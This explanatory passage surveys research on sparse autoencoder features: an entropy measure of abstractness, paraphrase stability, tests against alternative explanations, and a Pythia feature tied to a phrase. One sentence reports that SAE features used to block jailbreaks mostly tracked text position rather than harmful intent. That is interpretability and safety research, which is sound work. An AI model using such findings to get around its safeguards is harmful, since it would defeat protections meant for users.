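*Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (Lin, Sondhi and Qi, 2026) proposes a measure of the abstractness that Heap and colleagues found missing from standard scores. The method calculates each text position's share of the influence on a feature, then takes the entropy of those shares. A feature that depends only on the current token gets 0. When a feature that depends on context was paired with one that depends on a token, the measure ranked the contextual one higher in 73% to 84% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The measure also showed that, among features researchers had used to block jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), most of the effective ones responded to position in the text rather than to harmful intent.

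Paraphrasing a text is another way to test whether a feature tracks meaning or wording. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that rare features stayed active after a paraphrase 64.5% of the time when the autoencoder kept 32 features active, but only 49.7% of the time when it kept 128, even though reconstruction improved. Changing the training raised the rate by 8.83 percentage points. Some features rightly track wording, so a feature that fails this test may just need a narrower description.

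*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should test any such finding against explicit alternative explanations. Its title refers to a brain-scanning study in which a standard statistical analysis showed signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. The right alternative depends on the claim. Comparison with a random transformer tests whether a feature reflects training, and comparison with a random dictionary tests whether the autoencoder had to learn it. Neither comparison shows that the model uses the feature. To show that, researchers have to intervene on the model.

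A feature that seems to represent a concept may only be responding to a word. In the trained Pythia model, one feature's automatic description was about economic concepts, growth and progress, but its three strongest examples all contained the phrase "Economic Development". A researcher could test this by giving the model passages about economic growth that avoid the word "development", and passages about child development, and seeing which activate the feature.
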